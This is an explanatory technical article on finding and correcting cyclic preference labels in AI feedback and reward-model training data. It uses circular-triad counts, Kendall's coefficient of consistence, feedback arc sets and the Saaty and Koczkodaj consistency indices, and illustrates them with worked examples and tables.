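# Finding and correcting cyclic preference labels in AI feedback data with consistency indices for paired comparisons

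## Preference labels, reward models and the problem of cycles

A preference label records that a rater judged one response to a prompt better than another. Developers of language models collect many of these labels from people and AI models, and use them to steer a model towards the answers that raters prefer. The labels can contradict one another. If a rater prefers response A to response B, B to C, and C to A, the labels form a cycle, a chain of preferences that returns to its start. No ranking of the responses agrees with all three labels.

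Since 1940, statisticians and later decision analysts have developed consistency indices, which measure how far a set of comparisons is from being free of contradictions, and procedures for correcting an expert's contradictory answers. The question is whether these tools can find bad preference labels before anyone trains a model on them, and which bad labels they miss.

### From two responses to a label

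The basic unit of data is a labelled pair of responses. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (the usual name for training on preference labels), Lambert gives the example of two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One names and explains Rayleigh scattering, while the other ends with "basically just physics". The rater picks the first, and the pair goes into the dataset with that response marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

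The rater may be a person or an AI model, and researchers call an AI rater a judge. A language model can serve as a judge with only a prompt. In a well-known version, the model receives the question and both answers, writes an explanation, and then gives a verdict in a fixed format: the first answer, the second, or a tie.

Raters often give more information than which response they prefer. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which ran from "A much better" to "B much better" with no option for ties, and a public comparison site that allows ties. Almost everyone then discards the strength of the preference and trains only on which response was chosen and which was rejected. Some consistency tools need the strengths, so they can't be used later.

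### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to give each response a single score. In the most common design it is a language model with one extra layer, which turns a prompt and a response into a number. The labels contain no numbers, though, only winners and losers, so training needs a formula that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. Writing r(A) for the score of response A, it sets

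P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and reports that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Lambert treats it as a useful approximation that worked in early systems and remained in use.

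Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm of the probability and flipping its sign gives a loss for each label:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))).

The loss is about 0.05 if the chosen response leads by three points, log 2 (0.69) if the two scores are equal, and 3.05 if the chosen response trails by three points. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest losses. After the reward model is trained, the developer uses its scores to pick the best of many new responses or as the reward in further training, so errors in the scores carry over into the finished system.

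### Why no set of scores reproduces a cycle

Preferences are transitive if a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A rater may instead prefer C to A, which creates a cycle. A reward model that gives each response a single score r cannot reproduce this cycle, because r(A) would have to be higher than r(B), r(B) higher than r(C), and r(C) higher than r(A), which would make r(A) higher than itself. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) states that the Bradley-Terry model rules out cyclic preferences by construction.

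Cyclic labels can still occur where the model holds, but only as noise. The model gives probabilities, so a rater who follows it exactly will still produce a cycle now and then by chance. If three responses are equally good and the rater in effect tosses a coin for each pair, the three labels can come out in eight equally likely ways. Two of these are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is one in four. Hamilton and colleagues also note that under any Bradley-Terry model, whatever the scores, a cycle is exactly as likely to run in one direction as the other, so its direction carries no information.

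What scores does training settle on, then, when the labels are A over B, B over C and C over A? Call the three score gaps x = r(A) − r(B), y = r(B) − r(C) and z = r(C) − r(A). They always add up to zero. The total loss is

log(1 + exp(−x)) + log(1 + exp(−y)) + log(1 + exp(−z)).

Each term in the loss is the same convex (upward-curving) function of its gap, so the average of the terms is at least the function's value at the average gap. Because the average gap is zero, the total loss is at least 3 log 2, and it equals 3 log 2 only when all three gaps are zero. The best fit therefore gives A, B and C equal scores and each label a probability of one half. The loss is then log 2 per label, the same as for a model that has learned nothing.

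Giving A, B and C different scores increases the loss. If the model scores A one point above B and B one point above C, the first two labels each add a loss of 0.31, but the third adds 2.13 because C scores two points below A. The total rises from 2.08 with equal scores to 2.75.

A second argument also leads to equal scores and shows what information the fit discards. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* cites a result by the statistician Stephen Fienberg that, at the best fit, each item's expected number of wins equals its observed number. In the cycle, every response has won one of its two comparisons, and equal scores give each response exactly one expected win. For a given set of compared pairs, the fit depends only on the win counts. Reversing all three labels still leaves every response with one win, so the scores do not change. They would also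 be the same if raters had compared each pair twice and split evenly every time. A cycle and indifference can therefore produce the same scores, which is a good reason to look for cycles in the labels themselves.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, tested the limitation directly by building four datasets with cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a large collection of responses with AI ratings. One such cycle prefers honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over honesty. Bradley-Terry reward models predicted 50.0, 61.6, 62.4 and 62.9 percent of the comparisons correctly, while a model designed to represent cycles predicted all of them correctly. The paper likens the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, which seems a little harsh for three of the four. A strict ranking of three responses can match at most two of the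 three labels in a cycle, and those three figures are not far below two thirds. Because the datasets were built to be cyclic, the experiment does not show how common cycles are in ordinary data.

### A running example

Suppose one prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, and a rater compares every pair, giving six labels. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, while D loses to all three. These labels form a tournament, a graph in which each pair is joined by one arrow from the winner to the loser. Any three items in a tournament make up a triad. Kułakowski (2017) explains in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* that a triad without ties is either consistent, meaning it follows a ranking, or circular. Here the triad of A, B and C is circular, and the three triads containing D are consistent.

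A, B and C have two wins each, so the Bradley-Terry model again gives them equal scores. D has no wins, and Newman (2022) shows in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* that such an item gets a strength of zero, which corresponds to a score of minus infinity. A finite best fit exists only if the arrows lead from every item to every other, directly or through other items. No arrow leaves D, so these comparisons have no finite best fit. Newman solves this by adding a mild prior assumption about how strong an item is likely to be. D's score then becomes finite, and A, B and C each have about an 82 percent chance of beating it.

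Without the prior, the loss on D's three labels approaches zero as D's score falls, and the average loss over all six labels approaches 0.35. D's near-zero losses lower the average enough to suggest a respectable fit, even though the model predicts the other three labels no better than a coin toss.

Suppose that the true order is A, B, C, D and that the label putting C over A was a mistake. The best fit ties A, B and C at the top, so one wrong label has cancelled two right ones. An actual reward model can also draw on labels from other prompts, because it computes every score from the text with weights that all prompts share. If those labels favour responses like A, A's score may stay ahead, but the cycle still pulls the three scores together.

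Reversing any one of the three labels in the cycle produces a perfect ranking, but each reversal produces a different winner. Reversing C over A puts A first, reversing A over B puts B first, and reversing B over C puts C first. The six labels are symmetric between A, B and C, so they give no reason to prefer one repair over another. A developer can tell from the labels that something is wrong, but not which label to correct.

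### Expert matrices and feedback datasets

Kułakowski traces paired comparison to a voting system that Ramon Llull proposed in the thirteenth century. Measures of consistency are much more recent. In *On the Method of Paired Comparisons*, Kendall and Babington Smith (1940) dealt with judgments that record only which item is better. Their index compares the number of circular triads with the largest number possible. *The number of circular triads in a pairwise comparison matrix* traces the test to sensory testing, where a subject picks the winner of each pair.

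The graded version came from Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*. An expert rates how strongly one item outweighs another on a scale from 1 to 9, and the ratings fill a table called a pairwise comparison matrix. To be consistent, the ratings must multiply correctly as well as avoid cycles. An expert who rates A at twice B and B at three times C should rate A at six times C. A rating of four would be inconsistent, even though the ranking is still clear. Saaty's index measures how far the whole matrix is from satisfying this rule.

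Neither index was designed on the assumption that a contradiction must be a mistake. Kendall pointed out in 1955 that a preference may depend on several factors at once, so C can beat A even though A beats B and B beats C, and that one reason for comparing in pairs is to allow such effects to show. Lambert makes a related point about AI training. The theorem that justifies a single utility score, which von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947, assumes, among other things, that preferences are transitive, and preferences over complicated responses may not be. Saaty warned against trusting consistency too much, because making a matrix more consistent brings its entries closer to being logically related but does not necessarily bring the answer closer to the truth.

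Both methods were developed for a single expert who judges every pair in a small set of items. With n items that takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so four items need six and seven need 21. Saaty had small sets in mind, citing the finding that people can compare only about seven things at once. Because the comparisons are redundant, they can be checked against each other, since two comparisons among three items imply what the third should be.

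AI feedback datasets usually pool labels from many raters, each of whom sees only a small part of the data. They are also very sparse. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that a response typically appears in a single comparison, which leaves about N/2 comparisons for N responses. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Reward models need fewer because they predict the score from the text. Public leaderboards are much denser. In the data that Sun and colleagues cite, Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two chatbots, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model appeared in over 26,000 of them on average.

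Some developers collect several comparisons per prompt, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. The more common practice is to pair the responses off. If the developer in the running example had done this, comparing A with B and C with D, the dataset would hold two labels and no cycle, even if both labels were wrong.

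## Counting cycles in better-or-worse labels

When a rater has compared every pair of responses to a prompt, the number of comparisons each response won determines the number of circular triads. The count uses only which response the rater preferred in each pair, so it works on preference data even after developers have discarded the preference strengths.

Longer cycles need no separate search because every cycle in a tournament contains a circular triad (*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, 2026). For example, suppose a rater prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. The rater has also compared A with C. If C won, then A, B and C form a circular triad, and if A won, then A, C and D do. The same step shortens any longer cycle until a circular triad remains.

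### Circular triads from win counts

A set of n responses contains n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triads. In a consistent triad, exactly one response beats the other two. In a circular triad each response wins once, so no response beats both of the others. A response with s wins beats both members of s(s − 1)/2 different pairs, which puts it at the top of that many consistent triads. Adding these numbers up over all responses counts every consistent triad once, and subtracting them from the total leaves the circular ones:

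circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2.

The running example has four triads. A, B and C each have two wins and contribute 1 to the sum, while D has no wins and contributes 0. That leaves 4 − 3 = 1 circular triad.

Kułakowski points out that the formula takes on the order of n² steps, compared with n³ for inspecting every triad. An even quicker check shows whether a set is free of cycles. Iida (2009), in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, states that the win counts are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 if and only if the comparisons contain no circular triads and no ties. The running example has win counts of 2, 2, 2 and 0, so it fails this check. Win counts do not show which triads are circular. *Tournaments, transitivity and pairwise comparison matrices* (1998) finds them with linear programming, though for a handful of responses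 a program can check every triad.

Kendall and Babington Smith's index also needs the largest possible number of circular triads. The wins always total n(n − 1)/2, one per label, so only their spread matters. Suppose one response has p wins and another has q, with p at least two larger than q. Moving one win from the stronger response to the weaker lowers the sum in the formula by p − 1 − q, which is at least 1, and so adds circular triads. The maximum therefore comes when the wins are as even as possible. For odd n, every response has (n − 1)/2 wins. For even n, half the responses have n/2 wins and half have one fewer. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

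maximum = (n³ − n)/24 for odd n, and (n³ − 4n)/24 for even n.

The coefficient of consistence, usually written ζ (zeta), is then

ζ = 1 − (circular triads)/(maximum).

The coefficient of consistence equals 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible. Four responses can have at most two circular triads, so the running example, which has one, scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

### What a coin-tossing rater would score

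For four responses, tossing a coin for every label gives a coefficient of 0.5 on average, so a coefficient of 0.5 does not mean that a rater is half consistent. Four responses form four triads, and each has a one in four chance of being circular when the labels are random, so on average one triad is circular.

If a rater tosses a coin for each of the six labels, the 64 possible outcomes are equally likely. Of these, 24 have no circular triad, 16 have one and 24 have two. The rater is therefore as likely to score a perfect 1 as a 0.

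A set of n responses has n! possible rankings and 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible label patterns. Dividing the number of rankings by the number of patterns gives the chance that random labels contain no cycle. The last column of the table below gives the largest number of circular triads that a rater can produce and still pass a test at the 5 percent level, meaning that random labels would produce so few only about 5 percent of the time. Iida compiled these limits from Kendall and Babington Smith and from later work.

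| Responses | Labels | Most circular triads possible | Random labels with no cycle | Average coefficient for random labels | Most circular triads at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 0.75 | cannot pass |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 37.5% | 0.5 | cannot pass |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 11.7% | 0.5 | cannot pass |
| 6 | 15 | 8 | 2.2% | 0.375 | 1 |
| 7 | 21 | 14 | 0.24% | 0.375 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | 20 | 0.015% | 0.3 | 7 |
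| 9 | 36 | 30 | 0.0005% | 0.3 | 13 |

With five responses or fewer, no set of labels can pass the test, because even perfectly consistent labels occur too often by chance. With nine responses, the test is easy to pass. Thirteen circular triads out of a possible 30 give a coefficient of only 0.57 but still count as significantly better than chance. Passing means only that the rater did not choose at random, which is a low standard for training data.

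Iida recommends the 10 percent level for human decisions because human judgment is ambiguous. At that level, Iida allows one circular triad among five items, which seems too generous. Of the 1,024 possible patterns for five items, 240 have at most one circular triad, so random labels would pass 23 percent of the time.

Developers have an advantage over someone testing a single expert because they have many prompts. If a judge guessed at random, four prompts with four responses each would all be free of cycles only 2 percent of the time (0.375 to the fourth power). A few dozen prompts are plenty to show that a judge is not guessing, but they can't show that the labels on any particular prompt are right.

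Iida describes two traditions that use the same table but start from opposite assumptions. In sensory testing, experimenters assume that the items have a true order and use the count of cyclic triads to decide whether the judge is capable. In decision analysis, analysts assume that the expert is competent and use the count to decide whether the items have an order at all. Neither assumption is safe when an AI judge compares open-ended answers, so we can't tell from the count alone whether the judge is poor or the responses have no clear ranking.

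Counting circular triads can also miss cycles in large sets of items. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) simulated 30 items with ten graded comparisons of every pair. They built two overlapping cycles into the average results, one among items 1, 2 and 3 and one among items 1, 2 and 4. A test that took the majority winner of each pair and counted circular triads detected the inconsistency in only 7.8 percent of runs. A version that used the strengths of the comparisons detected it in 49.6 percent, and a test that added up the misfit across all pairs detected it in 81.8 percent.

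The plain count does so badly because it varies too much by chance to reveal two extra circular triads. Thirty items have 4,060 triads. If the items were equally good, random labels would make roughly 1,015 of those triads circular, with a standard deviation of about 28.

### Which wrong labels produce cycles

Suppose the true order of five responses is A, B, C, D, E, and a rater gets nine of the ten labels right but puts E over A. A still beats B and B beats E, so A, B and E form a circular triad. C and D each form one with A and E in the same way. The wrong label therefore produces three circular triads, all containing that label, and the coefficient drops to 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

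If the rater instead puts C over B and gets everything else right, the labels fit the ranking A, C, B, D, E perfectly, so there are no circular triads and the coefficient is 1.

In general, reversing the label between two responses d places apart creates d − 1 circular triads, because each response ranked between them forms a cycle with the pair. Responses ranked above or below both can't be part of a cycle, since they still beat both or lose to both.

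If the labels contain only one mistake and it is between neighbours in the ranking, counting cycles won't detect it. With n responses, neighbours make up n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 2/n of them. That is half of the pairs with four responses, 40 percent with five and 20 percent with ten.

Raters are more likely to mislabel responses that are close in quality, though. Under the Bradley-Terry model with five responses spaced one point apart, the chance of a wrong label is 27 percent when comparing neighbours and under 2 percent when comparing the best response with the worst. About 70 percent of the wrong labels in such a set would be between neighbours, where a mistake is least likely to cause a cycle.

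The missed errors are often harmless, because neighbours are often close in quality. But distance here means places in the ranking, and two neighbours can be far apart in quality. Suppose A and B are both good answers and C is dangerous. A rater who prefers A to B, A to C, and C to B has made a serious mistake, but the labels still form a consistent ranking of A, C, B.

The rule also shows when a developer can locate a wrong label. In the example where E beats A, the false label belongs to all three circular triads, while every other label belongs to at most one. A developer who can assume there is only one mistake can therefore identify it. When the wrong label is for a pair at a distance of two, as in the running example, there is only one circular triad, and the developer can't tell which of its three labels is wrong.

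A low coefficient is a poor guide to how hard the labels are to fix. If the only wrong label among four responses puts D over A, there are two circular triads, A-B-D and A-C-D, and the coefficient is 0. This set is still easier to repair than the running example, which has a coefficient of 0.5, because D over A is the only label the two triads share.

Cycles are harder to correct when a prompt has several wrong labels. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, a study of language models as judges of who should get scarce services first, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) observe that a circular triad needs either one wrong label between the first and last items in the true order or two wrong labels between neighbours. If the true order is A, B, C, the rater might wrongly put B over A and C over B while correctly putting A over C. Someone who trusts the two wrong labels because they are the majority, and reverses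 A over C, gets C, B, A, the reverse of the true ranking.

Where the Bradley-Terry model holds, half of all circular triads have two wrong labels. Hamilton and colleagues noted that a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction under this model. One direction contains a single wrong label and the other contains two.

Errors that follow a consistent rule may produce no cycles. For example, a judge who always picks the longer response ranks the responses by length, and a ranking contains no cycles. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias.

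Consistency within one set of labels is also weak evidence that the judge would give the same labels again. A judge could make up a new random ranking each time, answer every comparison from it, and always score 1. Pokharel and colleagues tested three small language models on four datasets of homeless households and emergency patients. Llama had the highest coefficient on all four. Qwen had the lowest on three, but its final rankings were the most repeatable on all four.

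### More responses and missing labels

Researchers often compare coefficients from sets of different sizes, which can mislead. Pokharel and colleagues separate out the share of triads that are circular, r, and rewrite the coefficient as

ζ = 1 − r × f(n),

where f(n) is 4(n − 2)/(n + 1) for odd n and 4(n − 1)/(n + 2) for even n. The factor f(n) equals 1 for three responses, 2 for four and 2.8 for eight, and approaches 4 as n grows. If 5 percent of triads are circular, the coefficient is 0.95 with three responses, 0.90 with four and 0.86 with eight, and it sinks towards 0.80. The rater's rate of contradiction is the same throughout.

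How r changes as responses are added depends on where those responses come from. In a Bradley-Terry model with equal spacing, every new response makes the ranking longer. Most triads then contain responses that are far apart and easy to judge, so r shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n² and the coefficient rises towards 1. In the data from the three language models, however, r stayed about constant.

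Pokharel and colleagues' method largely guarantees this result, which they present as a difference between real judges and the model. They varied n by drawing random subsets of items from the same comparisons. Every triad is equally likely to land in a subset, so the average share of circular triads should barely change, whoever the judge is. The observation is still useful because developers usually sample the responses to a prompt from one model or a fixed group of models, which resembles drawing from one pool. The expected value of r is then the same whether they sample four responses or eight, so r is better than the coefficient for comparisons across different numbers of responses.

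The share r can also be estimated when some labels are missing. If the labelled pairs are a random selection, the share of circular triads among triads with all three labels is an unbiased estimate of r. In a simulation with 30 items and a true coefficient of 0.859, the average estimate stayed close to that value even when only 20 percent of pairs had labels, though individual estimates varied more.

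With 30 items, that 20 percent still leaves about 32 complete triads. A prompt with four responses has only four triads, and missing labels can easily leave all of them incomplete. Suppose the rater prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and nobody has compared A with C or B with D. The labels contain a cycle but no complete triad. Counting triads misses this cycle, because a longer cycle guarantees a cyclic triad only when every pair has a label.

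### Ties

The formulas so far assume that every comparison has a winner. They still apply if raters must always choose one, at random if necessary, but equally good responses can then form cycles by chance, even though the rater has made no mistake.

Kułakowski extends the count to labels with ties. A triad with ties is consistent if all three pairs are tied, or if two responses tie and both beat the third or both lose to it. It is inconsistent if A beats B and B beats C but A ties with C, or if A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. Including the two kinds of triad without ties, there are seven kinds in total.

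Ties allow far more inconsistency. Suppose A beats B, C beats D, and the other four pairs tie. Each of the four triads then has one win and two ties, so all four are inconsistent, whereas without ties at most two can be. The worst case for any number of items has the same structure. The items form two halves, every pair with one item from each half ties, and each half is as circular as possible. Any triad with members from both halves then has one win and two ties, so it is inconsistent.

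When ties are allowed, every triad can be inconsistent for up to six items. As the number of items grows further, the largest possible share of inconsistent triads falls towards 81.25 percent, compared with 25 percent without ties. Kułakowski's generalised coefficient divides the number of inconsistent triads by the maximum possible with ties, which is 4 for four items, 10 for five and 20 for six.

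Changing the maximum changes the scores even of labels that contain no ties. If the rater was allowed to declare ties, the running example has one inconsistent triad out of a possible four, so its generalised coefficient is 0.75 instead of 0.5. A reported coefficient should therefore come with a statement of whether ties were allowed.

Some of these inconsistent triads are also reasonable. Kendall and Babington Smith listed differences too small for the judge to notice among the possible causes of circular triads, and the same explanation applies to ties. If a rater can't tell A from B or B from C, the two small differences may still add up to one that the rater notices between A and C. A rater who gives two ties and a win is then accurately reporting what they can distinguish, but Kułakowski's index counts the triad as inconsistent.

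Chance baselines also become less certain. Iida notes that the probability of a random tie depends on the scale: 1/17 if the rater picks at random from Saaty's full scale and its reciprocals, 1/9 if only the odd numbers are available, and 1/3 if a win, a loss and a tie are equally likely. Iida proposes merging tied items where the other labels agree and asking the expert again where they don't. This works when the expert is available, but is less practical for a finished dataset.

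### Other ways to measure cycles

Researchers who work with AI judges have mostly stopped using the coefficient of consistence. Their measures start from the same better-or-worse labels but count different things.

The minimum feedback arc set is the smallest set of labels whose removal leaves no cycle. Its size equals the number of labels that disagree with the best-fitting ranking. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look instead for the labels that remain, which form the largest set without a cycle. They note that finding the exact answer is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the graph grows. This hardly matters for a single prompt, because a computer can try every possible ranking of the responses. There are 24 rankings for four responses and 40,320 for eight.

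If a true ranking exists, removing every wrong label would remove every cycle, so the size of the minimum feedback arc set is a lower bound on the number of wrong labels. This bound can be far too low. For example, a rater who gets every label backwards produces no cycles and scores zero. The measure can grow with the number of labels but never exceeds half of them, because for any ranking, either it or its reverse agrees with at least half the labels. With three or four responses, the measure is never more than one.

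Liu, Zhang and colleagues introduced the cycle incidence rate, the share of prompts whose comparison graph contains at least one cycle. A prompt with one circular triad counts the same as a prompt with dozens. Ties add no arrow to the graph, so they can't create a cycle.

The rate rises steeply with the number of responses, because each new response adds triads and one circular triad is enough to count the prompt. Random labels without ties give a rate of 25 percent for three responses, 62.5 percent for four and 88.3 percent for five. For a much better judge, with 5 percent of triads circular, the rate still rises from 5 percent with three responses to between 10 and 20 percent with four, depending on how often a prompt has two circular triads. Liu, Zhang and colleagues fix the number of responses at four for this reason.

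*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts responses instead of prompts. It divides each graph into strongly connected components, the largest groups in which every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows. A response that belongs to no cycle forms a component alone. The measure is the share of all responses, across prompts, that lie in components of three or more, excluding components in which every pair ties. For random labels without ties, the average share is 25 percent with three responses, 56 percent with four, 79 percent with five and 98 percent with eight, so the measure has little room to distinguish between poor judges when sets are large.

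The transitivity score in *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is the share of K-item groups that contain no cycle, computed on up to 1,000 groups sampled from a larger set. The best score is 1. With K = 3 and a label for every pair, the score estimates 1 − r. With K = 4, four responses per prompt and no ties, its average over prompts is one minus the cycle incidence rate.

The score does not change systematically with the size of the full set, as long as K stays the same and the items come from one pool. It falls as K increases. The paper attributes this fall to K items having 2^K possible patterns of labels, of which only K! are transitive. The correct number of patterns is 2^(K(K−1)/2). The two expressions agree for K = 3, but for K = 4 the paper's formula gives only 16 patterns, fewer than the 24 that are transitive. With the correct count, the score for random labels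 still falls, from 0.75 at K = 3 to 0.117 at K = 5.

Missing labels can make this score too high, because a group with too few labels to form a cycle counts as transitive. For example, the four-response cycle without diagonals scores a perfect 1 at K = 3 but 0 at K = 4. Liu, Guo and colleagues illustrate this case.

The table shows the measures for six small sets without ties or missing labels. The labels follow alphabetical order except where stated.

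| Labels | Circular triads | Coefficient | Minimum feedback arc set | Contains a cycle | Share in cyclic components | Transitivity score, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four responses, C over A (the running example) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | yes | 75% | 0.75 |
| Four responses, D over A | 2 | 0 | 1 | yes | 100% | 0.5 |
| Five responses, C over B | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | 0% | 1 |
| Five responses, E over A | 3 | 0.4 | 1 | yes | 100% | 0.7 |
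| Six responses, F over A | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | yes | 100% | 0.8 |
| Six responses, C over A and F over D | 2 | 0.75 | 2 | yes | 100% | 0.9 |

The coefficient and the minimum feedback arc set rank the two sets of six responses in opposite orders. In the set with F over A, removing one label eliminates every cycle, but the coefficient is only 0.5. The set with C over A and F over D has two separate cycles and needs at least two labels removed, yet its coefficient is higher, at 0.75. The coefficient gives more weight to mistakes between responses that are far apart in the ranking. The minimum feedback arc set counts each label once, so it is the more natural choice for estimating how much data needs correcting.

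The newer measures also differ in how they treat ties. Yu and colleagues show the judge each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. They draw a tie as arrows in both directions. If A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, the arrows lead from A to B to C and, through the tie, back to A, so all three responses lie in a cyclic component. The cycle incidence rate leaves out the tie, so it counts no cycle here.

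A single tie can greatly change Yu and colleagues' measure. If a judge ranks ten responses perfectly except for a tie between the best and the worst, the tie joins the two ends of the ranking, so all ten fall into one component and the share is 100 percent. Eight of the 120 triads are inconsistent by Kułakowski's count, which gives a generalised coefficient of 0.93.

Published figures depend on these choices as well as on the quality of the judges. Yu and colleagues report 68 percent for one advanced judge, measured as a share of responses, with ties included and at least seven responses per question. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report between 5 and 9 percent for several others, measured as a share of prompts, with ties left out and four responses per prompt. These figures alone don't show which judges contradict themselves more often.

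## Consistency indices for graded comparisons, and what they do with binary labels

Counting cycles gives a narrow win the same weight as a decisive one. A rater who also states how much better the preferred response is gives more information, and can contradict themselves in more ways. Decision analysts call a cycle an ordinal inconsistency because it concerns only the direction of the preferences. A cardinal inconsistency is a contradiction between the stated strengths of the preferences. Pant, Kumar and Mazurek (2024) explain in *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* that every ordinal inconsistency is also a cardinal one, but that strengths can conflict without any cycle.

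None of the commonly used indices of strengths covers both kinds, and they are even harder to interpret when the labels contain no strengths.

### Ratios that should multiply

Write a_ij for the entry in a pairwise comparison matrix that rates item i against item j. The matrix is reciprocal, meaning that a_ji = 1/a_ij, so the rater only has to fill in half of it. Saaty's rule that consistent ratings must multiply correctly then becomes

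a_ik = a_ij × a_jk for all i, j and k.

This rule holds exactly when every item has a positive weight w and every entry is the ratio of two weights, a_ij = w_i/w_j.

Bradley-Terry reward models follow the same rule. In these models, the odds that A beats B, P/(1 − P), equal exp(r(A))/exp(r(B)). Odds of 2 for A over B and 3 for B over C therefore imply odds of 6 for A over C. A matrix of such odds is always consistent, with exp(r) as the weights. Brunelli (2015) notes in *Studying a set of properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* that matrices of ratios and tables of preference probabilities have the same mathematical structure, so results about one also apply to the other.

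For three items, a single number T describes the whole contradiction. T is the ratio between the direct comparison of A with C and the value implied by the other two comparisons, with the larger divided by the smaller so that T is at least 1. The expert mentioned earlier rated A at four times C when the other two ratings implied six, so T = 6/4 = 1.5.

### An average and a worst case

Saaty's index uses an eigenvalue of the matrix. If the matrix is consistent, multiplying it by its weights gives the same weights times n, because row i adds up n terms a_ij w_j that all equal w_i. This makes n the largest eigenvalue. Any inconsistency raises the largest eigenvalue, λmax, above n, and the index is

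CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1).

CI measures the average error of the comparisons relative to the weights in the eigenvector for λmax. If e is the factor by which a comparison differs from the ratio of its two weights, CI equals half the average of e + 1/e − 2 over all pairs. This follows from dividing each row of the eigenvalue equation by its weight and adding up the rows. A comparison that agrees with the weights has e = 1, so its term is zero.

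Saaty divided the index by its average for random matrices of the same size to get the consistency ratio, and accepted matrices with a ratio of up to 0.1. The averages come from simulations and vary a little. *Preference Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Siraj, 2011) lists two sets of them. Saaty's values are 0.58 for three items, 0.90 for four and 1.12 for five, while longer simulations gave 0.5245, 0.8815 and 1.1086.

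For three items, λmax = 1 + T^(1/3) + T^(−1/3). The expert with T = 1.5 has a consistency index of 0.009 and a consistency ratio below 0.02. A three-item matrix stays under the 0.1 cutoff for the consistency ratio until T reaches 2.76, using Saaty's average index for random matrices, or 2.63, using the later average.

Koczkodaj proposed a simpler and stricter index in 1993. Bozóki, Fülöp and Koczkodaj (2018) show in *An LP-based inconsistency monitoring of pairwise comparison matrices* that it equals 1 − 1/T for a single triad. For a larger matrix, it is the highest value among its triads. The usual limit is 1/3, which corresponds to T = 1.5, so the same expert's comparisons are exactly at Koczkodaj's limit and well within Saaty's.

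With three items, the two indices differ only in strictness. Bozóki and Rapcsák (2008), in *On Saaty's and Koczkodaj's inconsistencies of pairwise comparison matrices*, give a formula that converts one into the other. Saaty's limit of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.62 or 0.64 on Koczkodaj's index. With more items no such formula exists, because Saaty's index is an average and Koczkodaj's is a maximum.

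Koczkodaj and Szwarc use this difference to criticize Saaty's index in *On Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons* (2013). In their six-item example, 14 of the 15 comparisons are ties, and the other rates one item at six times another. Saaty's index is 0.081 and the consistency ratio is 0.066, so the matrix passes. With enough items, an error of any size would pass. Koczkodaj's index for this matrix is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, far above the limit.

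The objection is fair if the aim is to find a single bad label, and the worst triad also shows where to look for it. But an average is better for judging a rater's overall reliability. A maximum can't distinguish a rater who made one bad mistake from a rater who made fifty, and it tends to rise with the number of items because more triads give more chances for a large error.

### What the axioms settle

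Analysts have proposed dozens of other indices, often without arguing that they measure inconsistency properly. Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2013) therefore set out five requirements in *Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*. An index should take one particular value for all consistent matrices and for no others. It should not depend on the order of the items. It should not fall when all preferences are strengthened by raising every entry to the same power above 1, or when one comparison in a consistent matrix moves further from its consistent value. Finally, tiny changes in the entries should cause only tiny changes in the index. Brunelli later added a sixth requirement, that reversing every preference should leave the index unchanged.

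Four of the seven indices that Brunelli and Fedrizzi examined fail at least one of these conditions. One of the four is the harmonic consistency index, which uses the column totals of the matrix. In an example with four items, strengthening the preferences first raises this index but then lowers it towards zero, the value for perfect consistency, even though the contradictions between the strengths keep growing.

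Saaty's index meets the five original axioms. It also meets the sixth, because reversing every preference does not change the eigenvalues of the matrix. Brunelli proves that Koczkodaj's index meets all six. The axioms rule out some poor indices, but they don't determine whether to use an average or a worst case, and none of them justifies a limit of 0.1 or 1/3.

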